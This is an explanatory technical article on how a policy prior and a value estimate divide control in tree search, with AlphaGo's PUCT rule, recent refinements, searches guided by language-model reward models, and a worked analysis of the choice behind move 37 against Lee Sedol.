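# Policy Prior and Value Estimate: Which One Steers a Tree Search

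## What do the policy and the value estimate each do in a tree search?

Tree search chooses an action by exploring branching sequences of possible future actions and judging where they lead. Chess and Go programs have worked this way for decades, and researchers now run similar searches over the reasoning steps of language models. Modern versions use a learned policy, which gives a probability to each possible next action, and a learned value estimate, which predicts how well things will turn out from a given state. Each has its own biases and errors from training, and the two can disagree. For example, the policy may give a move almost no probability while the value estimate rates the resulting position as winning. The system's choice then depends on how the search combines them.

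The standard example is AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. In October 2015 it beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none, the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the program in enough detail for readers to follow what each component contributes to a single move.

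### Why Go needs a search

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, trying to surround territory. A player has about 250 legal moves to choose from, and a game lasts about 150 turns, so there are roughly 250^150 possible sequences of moves. That number has 360 digits. (Chess has about 35 moves per turn and 80 turns per game, which gives a number with 124 digits.) No computer can work through every sequence, so a Go program has to skip almost all of them.

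A program can make a tree search smaller by cutting its depth or its breadth. The value estimate cuts the depth, because the program can look some moves ahead, stop, and use an estimate of the outcome in place of everything that would have followed. The policy cuts the breadth by limiting the search to moves that a good player might make. In chess, people had written good evaluation rules by hand, and Deep Blue used such rules to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Nobody had managed to do this for Go, and many researchers thought the game was too complex for the approach to work.

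### The four steps

AlphaGo uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows the tree a little at a time and mostly explores the branches that look best so far. "Monte Carlo" means estimating something by random sampling; earlier Go programs judged a position by playing many semi-random games from it. One pass through the tree is called a simulation, and the program's search budget is the number of simulations it can run before it must move.

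For every move in the tree the program keeps three numbers. The prior is the probability that the policy gave the move before the search had examined it. The visit count is the number of simulations that have passed through the move. The action value, usually written Q, is the average of the evaluations that the search has collected below it. Each simulation then goes like this:

1. Selection. The program starts from the position on the board and walks down the tree. At each position it takes the move with the largest sum of action value and a bonus, where the bonus grows with the prior and shrinks with visits.
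2. Expansion. When the walk reaches the edge of the tree, the program may add a new position there. The policy network processes that position once, and its probabilities become the priors of the moves available from it.
3. Evaluation. The program scores the position at the end of the walk in two ways. The value network gives a prediction, and a rollout gives a result: a fast, crude policy plays both sides to the end of the game, and the program counts +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. AlphaGo gives the two scores equal weight.
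4. Backup. The program carries the score back along the path it came down. Every move on the path gains one visit, and its action value becomes the new average.

Suppose a move has had three visits, with scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6. Its action value is the mean, 0.4. A fourth simulation goes one move deeper, finds a strong reply for the opponent and returns −0.8, which lowers the action value to 0.1. The search updates the action value with each new result, but it never changes the prior that the policy gave the move.

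When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, not the one with the highest action value, which estimates who is winning. Silver and colleagues chose visit count because it is less sensitive to outliers, such as a move with only two visits that has a high average by luck. If the most-visited move and the move with the highest action value differ, the match version of the program searches for longer. AlphaGo does use action value to decide when to resign, which it does when even its best move has less than about a 10% chance of winning.

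In the full AlphaGo program, the search selects the move, and the policy network affects the result only through the priors. *AlphaGo* (Hassabis, 2016), an announcement of the program for general readers, says that the policy network "selects the next move to play", which is true of the network running alone.

### AlphaGo's trained parts

The priors come from a 13-layer network trained to predict human moves. Silver and colleagues took 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on the KGS Go server, set aside a million for testing, and trained the network on the rest. Their best version predicted 57.0% of the test moves correctly, compared with the previous record of 44.4%.

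AlphaGo did not use that version in the match. It averages its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board and needs 55.3 milliseconds per position. The match network was smaller. It predicted 55.4% of the moves and needed 4.8 milliseconds. A policy that plays better on its own can still make the search worse. The slower network won 69% of the games when the two played each other without search, but only 5% when each supplied the priors for AlphaGo's search, presumably because it left time for so few simulations.

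The second trained part started as a copy of the imitation network and improved by self-play. It played against earlier versions of itself, and after each batch of games, training made the moves it had played in wins more probable and those in losses less probable. The improved network beat the imitation network in more than 80% of games. Without any search, it also won 85% of games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

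The value network, the third part, learned from games that this improved policy played against itself. An earlier attempt to train it on human games had failed because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share a single outcome. The network memorised games instead of learning to judge positions, and its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play, and the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. The network learned to predict the expected result if the improved policy plays both sides from the current position. Perfect play would give a better target, but its result is unknown.

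The last component is the rollout policy, a small model that matches local patterns of stones. It predicts only 24.2% of expert moves, but it picks a move in 2 microseconds, fast enough to play games to the end during the search.

In the finished program, the priors come from human games and the value network from self-play. Silver and colleagues chose this combination because it played best.

### The same parts around a language model

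A language model is already a policy, since it gives probabilities to continuations of a text. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the systems that build on this. The state is the text so far, and an action is the next piece of text, which may be one step of reasoning or a complete solution that later actions rewrite. There is no opponent, and adding a given step to a given text always produces the same new text.

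The proposer is the component that supplies candidates, and the evaluator is the component that scores them. Many evaluators are reward models, which are learned models that take a problem and a response and return a score. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. An outcome reward model scores the complete response, while a process reward model scores each reasoning step given the steps before it. Some process reward models estimate the chance that a step will lead to a correct final answer, which makes them similar to AlphaGo's value network. Others estimate whether the step itself is correct, though a correct step can still fail to lead to a correct answer. Some systems have no separate evaluator, and the language model grades its own steps.

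A verifier, strictly speaking, is an evaluator that checks correctness, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests. (The literature also uses the word for learned models that only estimate correctness, and this causes some confusion.)

AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, falls somewhere between Go and ordinary language. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a single network of 3 billion parameters that reads the current state of the proof and outputs a list of steps to try and a value, which estimates how many steps remain on the longest unfinished branch. A tree search modelled on AlphaGo's successors uses both. At the end, Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, accepts or rejects the result. AlphaProof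 therefore has a learned evaluator during the search and an exact one after it. A bad value estimate can send the search down useless branches for hours, but it cannot get a false proof accepted.

The simplest arrangement, best-of-N, barely has a tree. The proposer writes N complete answers, and the system returns the one the evaluator scores highest. Suppose there are only two possible answers, A and B, and the proposer writes A 90% of the time and B 10%. If the evaluator scores B higher, the system returns B whenever at least one of the N answers is B. That probability is 1 − 0.9^N, or 10% when N is 1, 52% when N is 7 and 90% when N is 22.

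Selection of this kind moves the system's answers away from what the proposer would have given unaided, and researchers measure the distance with KL divergence. This is a number that is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they come apart. To compute it, take the probability of each outcome under the new distribution, multiply it by the logarithm of the ratio of new to old, and add up the results. For a shift from 90/10 to 50/50, roughly what seven samples achieve, this gives

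0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.

A shift from 90/10 to 10/90 gives 1.76. The number measures how badly the old distribution predicts draws from the new one. It depends on the direction of the shift, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. Going from 50/50 to 90/10 gives 0.37, while the reverse gives 0.51. The number becomes infinite if the new distribution gives any weight to an outcome that was impossible under the old one. This can't happen with best-of-N, because it only returns answers that the proposer generated.

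### What it means to steer

A component steers a choice to the extent that replacing it, with the rest of the system held fixed, would change the choice. In the two-answer case with seven samples, replacing the evaluator with one that prefers A reduces the share of B from 52% to one in ten million, because B is now chosen only if all seven samples are B. Keeping the original evaluator but replacing the proposer with one that never writes B reduces the share to zero. Both components therefore steer the choice, but this test does not divide the credit between them into portions that sum to 100%. The result also depends on the replacement, since a new evaluator that also preferred B would have changed nothing.

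"Steering" a search can also mean determining which options it considers, which ones it keeps spending its budget on, or which one it finally chooses. In AlphaGo, the prior mostly affects which moves the search considers, since a move with a tiny prior gets few early visits or none. The action value has more effect on which moves keep getting visits. A fixed, unlearned rule then chooses a move by visit count, so the choice reflects whatever led the search to visit that move. Best-of-N has no middle stage. The proposer determines which options the system considers, and the evaluator determines which one it chooses. Wei and colleagues write that the evaluation signal "steers the entire search process". That is a fair description of how the search spends its budget and makes its final choice, but a poor one of how it gets its options, since the language model wrote the candidates in most of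 these systems.

Silver and colleagues ran something close to a replacement test on AlphaGo. They removed or swapped components, had the variants play each other at five seconds a move, and rated them on the Elo scale, where a 230-point gap means the stronger side wins about 79% of games.

| Source of the priors | Value network | Rollouts | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network | yes | yes | 2890 |
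| Policy network | no | yes | 2416 |
| Policy network | yes | no | 2177 |
| Small pattern-based policy | yes | yes | 2077 |
| Small pattern-based policy | yes | no | 1655 |
| Small pattern-based policy | no | yes | 1457 |
| Policy network alone, no search | no | no | 1517 |

Swapping the policy network for the cruder one lowers the program's Elo rating by 813 points, compared with 474 for removing the value network and 713 for removing the rollouts. Removing only one of these two evaluators understates what evaluation contributes as a whole, because the other compensates for its loss, so the larger drop from swapping the policy network doesn't show that the prior matters more. Removing both lowers the rating by 1373 points, but that variant also has no search. A more basic problem is that Elo measures strength, while the replacement test is about which moves a program plays, and two programs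 with the same rating may play quite different moves.

Image generation offers a cleaner case. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) reports a beam search, a procedure that carries forward a fixed number of the best partial results at each step. The image model and the procedure stayed the same while eight evaluators took turns. Some scored how attractive an image was, some how well it fitted the prompt, and some predicted human preferences. All eight improved on the model's output without search, and each did best on its own measure. Here the evaluator plainly set the direction in which the results moved. (The comparison held the image model fixed, so it cannot tell how much a different proposer would have mattered.)

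*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models, from 2 billion parameters up to OpenAI's GPT-4o, each as proposer and as evaluator, on problems with known answers. The proposer wrote 64 answers to a problem, the evaluator marked each as correct or incorrect, and the score was the share of truly correct answers among those that passed. When GPT-4o marked the answers, the gap between two Google proposers, Gemma2-27B and the smaller Gemma2-9B, shrank by 75.7%, partly because weaker models make mistakes that are easier to spot. Swapping the evaluator made little difference when the proposer was strong, or when the problems were very easy or very hard. In those cases, the small model Qwen2.5-7B did about as well as GPT-4o because neither helped much.

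This experiment concerns only what the system keeps. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) used a similar filter but varied its strength. The proposer, the open model Qwen3-8B, submitted eight programs for each of a set of difficult coding problems, and the study compared seven filters. The weakest accepted everything, three more rejected 25%, 50% and 75% of the wrong programs, and the last three ran the public tests, the private tests, or both. The study also trained the proposer separately for each target problem, on practice problems the model had generated itself. With the filter that accepts everything, where only the proposer can make a difference, this training raised the share of correct submissions by 35 percentage points. Its lead over the best rival method was widest with that filter and narrowed as the filter grew stronger. This fits the result with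 the two Gemma models, where the choice of proposer mattered less when the evaluator was better. The training did not bring the same gains on problems where the original model almost never wrote a correct program, and on such problems even a perfect filter has almost no correct programs to accept.

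## How does control pass from the prior to the value estimate as the search grows?

AlphaGo's selection bonus shrinks as a move gains visits, so the prior has the most influence early in a search and gradually gives way to the evaluations. The number of simulations this takes depends on the formula, and it can reach millions for a move to which the policy assigns a very low probability.

### The selection rule

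The AlphaGo family's rule is PUCT. At each position in the tree, the search takes the move a with the largest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the action value, which ranges from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P(a) is the prior, n(a) is the number of visits to the move, and N is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. The constant c sets the size of the bonus relative to the action values (AlphaGo used 5). The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when a move has no visits.

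Suppose c is 1 and a position with three moves has had 100 visits:

| Move | Prior | Visits | Action value | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.086 | 0.286 |
| B | 0.25 | 18 | 0.15 | 0.132 | 0.282 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.167 | 0.267 |

The next simulation goes to A. Move C has the lowest prior but the largest bonus, because it has had only two visits, and its bonus keeps growing until the search visits it again. If the next 300 visits all went to the other two moves, C's bonus would double to 0.333 and C would easily have the largest sum.

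Silver and colleagues note that PUCT at first favours moves with high priors and few visits, and in the long run favours moves with high action values, but they had no theory of how fast this change happens. Weichart (2025) traces the rule's history in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*. The older standard rule, UCT, uses a bonus without a prior, c × √(log N / (1 + n)), and has been proved to converge to the best move. AlphaGo's designers presented PUCT as a variant of an earlier rule with priors, but nobody published a complete proof for it, and most researchers assume the designers found the √N in its bonus by experiment.

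### What the rule approximates

*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill, Altché and colleagues, 2020) shows, in a derivation of only a few lines, that this hand-designed rule comes close to solving a well-defined problem.

Write y(a) for a move's share of the visits, counting one extra visit per move so that no share is zero. With |A| legal moves, y(a) = (1 + n(a)) / (|A| + N). The PUCT bonus is then equal to λ × P(a) / y(a), where

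λ = c√N / (|A| + N).

Now consider the quantity

Σ q(a) y(a) − λ × KL(P, y).

The first part is the average action value when the visits have shares y. The second part, weighted by λ, penalizes shares that differ from the prior. KL(P, y) is the sum of P(a) × ln(P(a)/y(a)) over the moves. The best-of-N example measured the divergence in the other direction, averaging over the new distribution. As y(a) increases, the whole quantity changes at the rate q(a) + λP(a)/y(a), which is the PUCT sum. Each simulation therefore adds a visit to the move whose extra share would raise the quantity fastest.

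The shares have to add up to 1, so at the maximum it can't help to take a little share from one move and give it to another. This means that every move has the same PUCT sum. Calling that common value α and solving for the share gives

y(a) = λ × P(a) / (α − q(a)),

where α is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, give this version of the argument and illustrate it with two slot machines that pay +1 or −1. One pays +1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. As the search runs, the two PUCT sums drift together. The worse machine never drops out altogether, but its share of the pulls falls roughly as 1/√N.

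AlphaGo's penalty for leaving the prior results from the shape of the bonus, whereas the designers of some other systems add such a penalty on purpose. Its weight λ fades roughly as 1/√N once the number of simulations, N, is well above the number of moves. With two moves and c = 1, λ is 0.098 after 100 simulations, 0.032 after 1,000 and 0.010 after 10,000, so a hundred times more search cuts the prior's influence to about a tenth.

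Actual visit counts only approximate the ideal shares. Grill and colleagues proved that PUCT never gives a visit to a move that is already above its ideal share. If the ideal shares stayed fixed, no move's share of the visits could differ from its ideal share by more than (|A| − 1) / (|A| + N). This limit is 1 percentage point with two moves and 100 simulations, but 13 points with 250 moves and 1,600 simulations. In an actual search, the ideal shares change as the action values change, so the visits can be further from them.

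### Finding a move and keeping it

The 1/√N fade applies to moves that already have action values. An unvisited move has none, so the program has to assign it a default. The search first visits the move when this default plus the move's bonus exceeds the rival move's value plus its bonus.

Take the simplest case, with c = 1, one unvisited move, and one rival that holds the rest of the prior and has had all the visits. Let the default be 0.1 below the rival's action value. The first visit then comes when

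P√N > 0.1 + (1 − P)√N / (1 + N).

| Prior of the unvisited move | Simulations before its first visit |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 260 |
| 0.001 | about 12,000 |
| 0.0001 | about 1 million |

For small priors, the wait is close to (0.1 / P)², so making the prior ten times smaller makes the wait about a hundred times longer. The last row shows the prior that AlphaGo's team reported for move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol.

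Now suppose that the search has looked at the move and found it to be 0.1 better than the rival. The formula for y gives its ideal share of the visits:

| Simulations | Prior 0.0001 | Prior 0.01 | Prior 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 11% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 69% | 87% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 90% | 95% |

After 1,000 simulations, it makes almost no difference whether the prior was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. When the prior is small and λ is below the 0.1 gap, the better move's share is approximately 1 − λ/0.1, which doesn't depend on the prior. So the prior largely determines whether the search finds a move within its budget, and the value estimate determines whether the search keeps visiting it. A move with a prior of 0.0001 needs about a million simulations to get its first visit, but if its value were available from the start, a thousand would be enough to give it most of the visits.

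This account is slightly too simple, because the search has to estimate the value from its own evaluations. If the first visit to a move with a prior of 0.001 still returns a score 0.1 below the rival's, the second visit comes only after about 44,000 simulations and the third after about 96,000. A move whose point becomes clear only several turns later may need many visits before its action value rises. In that case, the low prior and the poor first evaluation both hold it back.

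N also counts visits to a single position, which may be a small part of the whole search. With the same 0.1 gap, 100,000 simulations at the root are enough to try moves with priors down to about 0.0003. If 1,000 of those simulations reach a position further down the tree, they are enough to try only moves with priors down to about 0.004 there. The opponent's replies are in such positions, so a search can examine unusual moves at the root and still miss an unusual reply to them.

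### What shifts the thresholds

A larger c makes every bonus larger. With AlphaGo's value of 5, a move with a prior of 0.0001 gets its first visit after about 58,000 simulations instead of a million. But λ is also five times larger, so the prior influences the search for longer, and a better move needs about 25 times as many simulations to reach the same share.

Some programs let c grow during the search. One is Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. Lc0's *Engine parameters* lists a starting value of 1.75 and two other settings that make c increase with the logarithm of the visits. With those settings, c is about 2.6 after 10,000 visits and 14.5 after a million, and the move with a prior of 0.0001 gets its first visit after about 55,000 simulations. Because c grows, λ falls more slowly than 1/√N, so control passes to the action values more slowly.

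The default value given to unvisited moves can matter even more. According to Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, AlphaZero sets it to 0, the value of a draw. In a bad position, where the best known move has a value of −0.5, every untried move then looks like an improvement. In the two-move case, even an untried move with a prior of 0.0001 is visited after two simulations. If the known move has a value of 0.5 instead, that visit comes only after about 25 million simulations. Lc0 instead subtracts a certain amount from the parent position's value, which keeps the gap between the known move's value and the default more even across good and bad positions. The programs that Grill and colleagues tested use a more pessimistic default, the lowest value found anywhere in the tree. When the gap is 1 instead of 0.1, a move with a prior of 0.01 is first visited after about 10,200 simulations instead of 260.

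Programmers can also change the prior before the search uses it. An older list of options for Lc0 includes a policy temperature with a default of 2.2, which brings the priors closer together and widens the search. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With only two moves, a temperature of 2.2 turns a prior of 0.0001 into 0.015 and moves the first visit from a million simulations to about 150. The rise is smaller when many moves share the probability. Silver and colleagues list a temperature of 0.67 for AlphaGo, which would sharpen the priors under the usual convention. However, they write the number as a superscript on the policy, and if it is an exponent, it would flatten the priors.

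How the policy is trained has a similar effect. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo's imitation network supplied better priors than the stronger self-play network because humans choose from a diverse set of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on the single best one. The sharper self-play policy puts more of the good alternatives in the rows of the first table with long waits.

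During self-play training, but not in matches, AlphaZero also adds random noise to the priors at the root, replacing a quarter of each prior with a share of the noise. Most moves get almost none of the noise, and a few get a lot. A move that gets a tenth of it ends up with a prior of at least 0.025 and is first visited after about 70 simulations. Over thousands of training games, many moves with low priors get such a chance. The noise doesn't change the priors deeper in the tree.

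AlphaGo had another source of variety because it ran 40 simulations in parallel. While one simulation was following a move, the program counted three imaginary losses against that move to steer the others toward different moves. If the other 39 simulations were all following a move with 1,000 visits and an action value of 0, that value would briefly drop by about 0.05, half the gap in the examples above.

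### When the visits lag behind the values

A move that the search finds late starts far behind in visits. In the example with a prior of 0.01, the rival has 260 visits when the new move gets its first. Suppose this visit and later ones show that the new move is 0.1 better. Every simulation now goes to it, but at simulation 300 it has only 40 visits, or 13% of the total, although its ideal share is 44%. It takes the lead at about simulation 520. A program that stopped at simulation 400 and chose by visit count would play the rival, even though it had found a better move.

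It helps here that AlphaGo searches longer when the most-visited move is not the highest-valued one. With the extra simulations, the highest-valued move either overtakes the other in visits or has its action value fall back down. This rule can't help a move that the search never visited, because such a move has no measured action value.

### Very small budgets

Grill and colleagues argue that visit counts summarize a search poorly when the budget is small. With five simulations, every move's share of the visits is a multiple of one fifth, and most moves have no visits. In AlphaZero and similar systems, these shares also become the training target for the policy, which then supplies the priors for the next search. If PUCT never visits a move because its prior is low, the target does nothing to raise that prior, and the next search is likely to skip the move again.

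They therefore replaced the visit shares with the exact solution, λP/(α − q), for choosing moves inside the tree, choosing the final action and training the policy. The baseline was a scaled-down version of MuZero, a DeepMind system that searches in a learned model of its environment rather than using rules it is given.

On the Atari game Ms Pacman, which has at most 18 actions, both versions did worse with 5 simulations per step than with 50. With 5, the version that used the exact solution learned much faster and reached a clearly higher score, but with 24 or more the two were close. The researchers had tuned the settings for the original MuZero on this game, so the comparison did not favour their version.

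They also tested the three changes one at a time. With 5 simulations, most of the gain came from the new training target. With 50, the target made no noticeable difference, and the gain came mainly from sampling moves inside the tree according to the solution. This makes sense because positions deep in the tree get few visits even when the root gets many.

Tasks with more actions need more simulations before the visit counts become reliable. On Cheetah Run, a task with a simulated running robot and 30 effective actions, the exact solution did better at small budgets, and with 50 simulations it reached the same final score faster. In a comparison of final scores on four robot tasks, the exact solution was clearly ahead on one, 644 to 533, and within 16 points on the other three. These experiments did not record which moves the prior had kept out of the search, but they support the claim that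 PUCT's visit counts approach the exact solution as the budget grows, since the difference in scores mostly disappears.

### Refinements from 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods build on this analysis, and they change different parts of the handover.

Frankston and Howard's method, RMCTS, almost completely separates dividing the simulations from weighting the moves. The prior alone divides the simulations among the moves at each position, and the exact solution then sets each move's weight, from the bottom of the tree up. In one small example, going left from the start is worth 1, while going right leads to a second choice between −3 and 2. The priors are uniform and the budget is 1,003 simulations. Half the simulations go each way, regardless of the values found. At the second choice, the solution puts 99.6% of the weight on the move worth 2, which makes going right worth about 1.98. It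 then puts 98.4% of the weight at the start on going right. Averaging over the uniform prior would have valued going right at −0.5, so the search would have chosen left.

Because RMCTS doesn't need one simulation's result before it starts the next, it can process many positions at once. In Othello, with 256 simulations each, it lost to the ordinary search by an average of 4 discs over 64 games. With 512 simulations against the ordinary search's 256, it won by 7.2 discs and took 178 milliseconds per game, compared with 2.3 seconds. Frankston and Howard think RMCTS lost with the same number of simulations because its fixed allocation can't give more of them to a move that turns out well.

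Under the fixed allocation, a move with a prior of 0.0001 gets an average of one visit in 10,000 simulations, much sooner than under PUCT with a default value 0.1 below the rival move's. But if that single visit returns a score 0.1 above the rival's, the exact solution immediately gives the move 90% of the weight. PUCT would have run more simulations to check the score.

*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* deals with this problem directly. In this paper, Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) start from a related formula in which a move's new share is proportional to its prior times an exponential of its advantage, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average choice. They multiply each advantage by

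τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where σ² is the uncertainty of that move's evaluation and τ² describes how large real differences between moves tend to be. In the search, they let σ² shrink in proportion to the move's visits. If τ is 0.1 and a single evaluation has an error of 0.3, an apparent advantage of 0.1 counts as only 0.01 after one visit and as 0.092 after 100. A move therefore has to earn its way past the prior with repeated evaluations.

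Weichart uses the spread of the evaluations for a different purpose, to decide where to search. His rule PUCT-V replaces the PUCT bonus with

c₁ × P × σ × √N / (1 + n) + c₂ × P × log N / (1 + n),

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores that the search has collected below the move. Moves with erratic scores get more visits and moves with steady ones get fewer. He also derived a second version, UCT-V-P, from the older UCT rule. In artificial decision trees with 1,000 simulations, both made less costly choices than their counterparts without σ, and an informative prior helped all four rules considerably. In a set of simplified Atari games with 64 simulations per move, PUCT-V trained better policies than PUCT in the two games with random events, Asterix and Seaquest, and did about equally well in the deterministic ones. The extra computing time was negligible.

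These rules help mainly with moves the search has already visited, because an unvisited move has no scores whose spread the program could measure. If a program sets that spread to zero, only the log N term remains, and it grows very slowly. With Weichart's c₂ of 3 and a prior of 0.001, that term would reach 0.1 only after about 3 × 10¹⁴ simulations. AlphaGo's unproven √N grows faster, which is an advantage for very rare moves.

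Another approach draws moves at random in proportion to their ideal shares instead of always taking the largest sum. Under the exact solution, the expected first visit to the move with a prior of 0.0001 and a default 0.1 below its rival then comes after about 290,000 simulations instead of a million, and it can come much sooner. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026) uses random draws mainly to run simulations in parallel. Parallel copies of PUCT that start from the same numbers all follow the same path and get the same score from the value network. The paper's method draws many paths at once from a flattened distribution, merges the duplicates and reweights the results to correct for the flattening. It matched or outperformed methods based on imaginary losses in chess, Go, several control tasks and a puzzle game played by a language model.

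The evaluator can also directly help the search discover moves if it gives each unvisited move its own default value. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues tested this in 9 by 9 Go with Gumbel AlphaZero, a variant whose search method has also been tried on language models. It normally gives all unvisited moves at a position the same default. Discounting uncertain evaluations raised its rating by an average of 108 Elo points over five training runs. Adding a small network output that predicted a separate value for each move increased the gain to 277 points. The same output weakened the original version, presumably because the search relied on unreliable predictions for untried moves without discounting them. With the networks held fixed, the search that combined the discount with separate predictions was stronger than the other Gumbel versions and PUCT at every budget tested, in both 9 by 9 Go and chess.

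## What do move 37 and move 78 show about what guided AlphaGo?

In March 2016, AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. Discussions of what guided the program often cite two moves from the match. AlphaGo played move 37 in game 2, which it won, and Lee played move 78 in game 4, the only game AlphaGo lost. Google put the chance of each move being played at 1 in 10,000.

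### Move 37

Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone to press it toward the edge of the board. Players usually do this to stones on the third line from the edge. AlphaGo did it to a stone on the fourth line, which by conventional wisdom gives the opponent too much territory along the side. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *What was so great about Move 37* recalls that the professional Michael Redmond, commenting live, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it elsewhere because he assumed someone had entered the move wrongly. Lee took about 15 minutes to reply.

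Google wrote that move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being played by a human". AlphaGo's imitation network estimates how likely a human is to play each move, so the figure presumably comes from there. It doesn't measure how good the move is. With 36 stones on the board and 325 points empty, a player choosing at random would have picked this point about once in 325 tries. The network gave it roughly a thirtieth of that probability, which means it had learned that strong players avoid such moves.

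The estimate of 1 in 10,000 may also be quite inaccurate. Silver and colleagues report how often the network's top-ranked move matched the one the human played, but not whether humans play moves with that estimate about as often as it predicts.

### Did the evaluations override the prior?

Chris Maddison, who helped build AlphaGo, gave the usual interpretation in an interview for the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. He said that human-like preferences guide the search at first, but that AlphaGo "can overwhelm that bias" if it finds moves that lead to better outcomes.

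The argument from move 37 is that the evaluations overrode the prior. The policy gave the move a tiny prior, but AlphaGo played it, so it must have had the most visits. A move with a tiny prior can get the most visits only if its action value is higher than its rivals'.

The claim about visits follows from the PUCT rule. To overtake a rival, a move must receive a visit when the two have equal visit counts. At that point, the move with the smaller prior also has the smaller bonus, so the search picks it only if its action value is higher. The lead required can be very small. If the rival has a prior of 0.5, each move has a million visits and c is 5, a lead of about 0.0035 is enough, which is less than 0.2 percentage points in the estimated chance of winning. So move 37 only had to look slightly better than the alternatives for long enough to overtake them in visits.

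The search probably didn't use 1 in 10,000 as the prior, because AlphaGo first applied a setting of 0.67 to the policy's output. If 0.67 is an exponent, as the published formula suggests, it turns 0.0001 into 0.0021. Rescaling then lowers the result by an amount that depends on how the policy spread the rest of its probability. If 0.67 is instead a temperature, the exponent is 1/0.67 and the prior shrinks.

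The table shows the prior of move 37 under each reading and the wait before its first visit, assuming c = 5 and a default value 0.1 below the rival's. The last column uses DeepMind's figure of about 60,000 positions a second for AlphaGo's speed.

| Treatment of the policy's output | Prior of move 37 | Simulations before first visit | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 58,000 | 1 second |
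| Exponent 0.67 | 1 in 480 to 1 in 3,200 | 740 to 9,500 | under 0.2 seconds |
| Exponent 1/0.67 | 1 in 54,000 to 1 in 930,000 | 1.3 million to 350 million | 20 seconds to over 1.5 hours |

AlphaGo had two hours for the whole game, which rules out the longest waits. The flattening reading fits both the formula and the fact that AlphaGo found move 37. On that reading, the search would have tried the move almost at once, and the prior would have done little to hinder its discovery.

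The prior also depends partly on chance. Before AlphaGo passes a position to the policy network, it rotates or reflects the board in one of eight randomly chosen ways. The network's probabilities differ somewhat between the eight, so the prior in the match may not have been the one DeepMind later quoted.

Even if the evaluations overrode the prior, that doesn't show that the value network did. In the published program, half of each action value comes from rollouts. The main policy also affects the action value indirectly, because the action value is an average over the continuations searched below move 37, and the policy's priors guided the choice of those continuations for both players. So the evaluations could override the policy's prior for move 37 while still depending on its priors for later moves in the search.

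All of this assumes that the program in Seoul worked like the published one. Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's lead developers, discussed the two versions in a talk in June 2016. According to a summary in wineandgolover's forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, the match version was three to four stones stronger, so it could give the older version about that many extra stones at the start and still have an even game. DeepMind had improved both networks by then. It may also have changed the exponent, the constant c or the weight of the rollouts, which would change the numbers above. The argument about visits would still hold after all of these changes, as long as the program used PUCT and played the most-visited move.

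### Could AlphaGo have played something else?

*Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (Bailey, 2017) argues that AlphaGo could have played a different move. If DeepMind had trained a second AlphaGo in the same way, chance would have affected the training at several points. Self-play might never have explored moves like move 37, and the second program would then not have learned their value. Even the program that played Lee might have chosen differently on another run, because its rollouts could have returned worse results for the move or the search might never have tried it. The published description does not guarantee that the search visits every legal move.

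Bailey's conclusion seems right, but some of the reasoning needs correcting. PUCT always takes the move with the largest sum, though Bailey writes as if the tree search drew its moves at random. The randomness during a game comes from the rollouts, the rotations and reflections, and the timing of parallel simulations. Bailey also infers that move 37 must have had a very high action value, but a small lead is enough when the search is large. Bailey then attributes this value to the value network because the rollout policy had learned from human games. But a rollout begins after the move is on the board, so a policy that would never choose move 37 can still play on from it and win.

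Chance could more easily have changed the result if the alternatives were close, and later analysis with KataGo, a stronger open-source Go program, suggests they were very close. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have played one other exchange (a move and its reply) first, and then the same shoulder hit. KataGo's main developer, who took part in the LessWrong discussion, says modern programs' evaluation of the game hardly changes through move 37 and the next two or three moves. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options that were about equally good.

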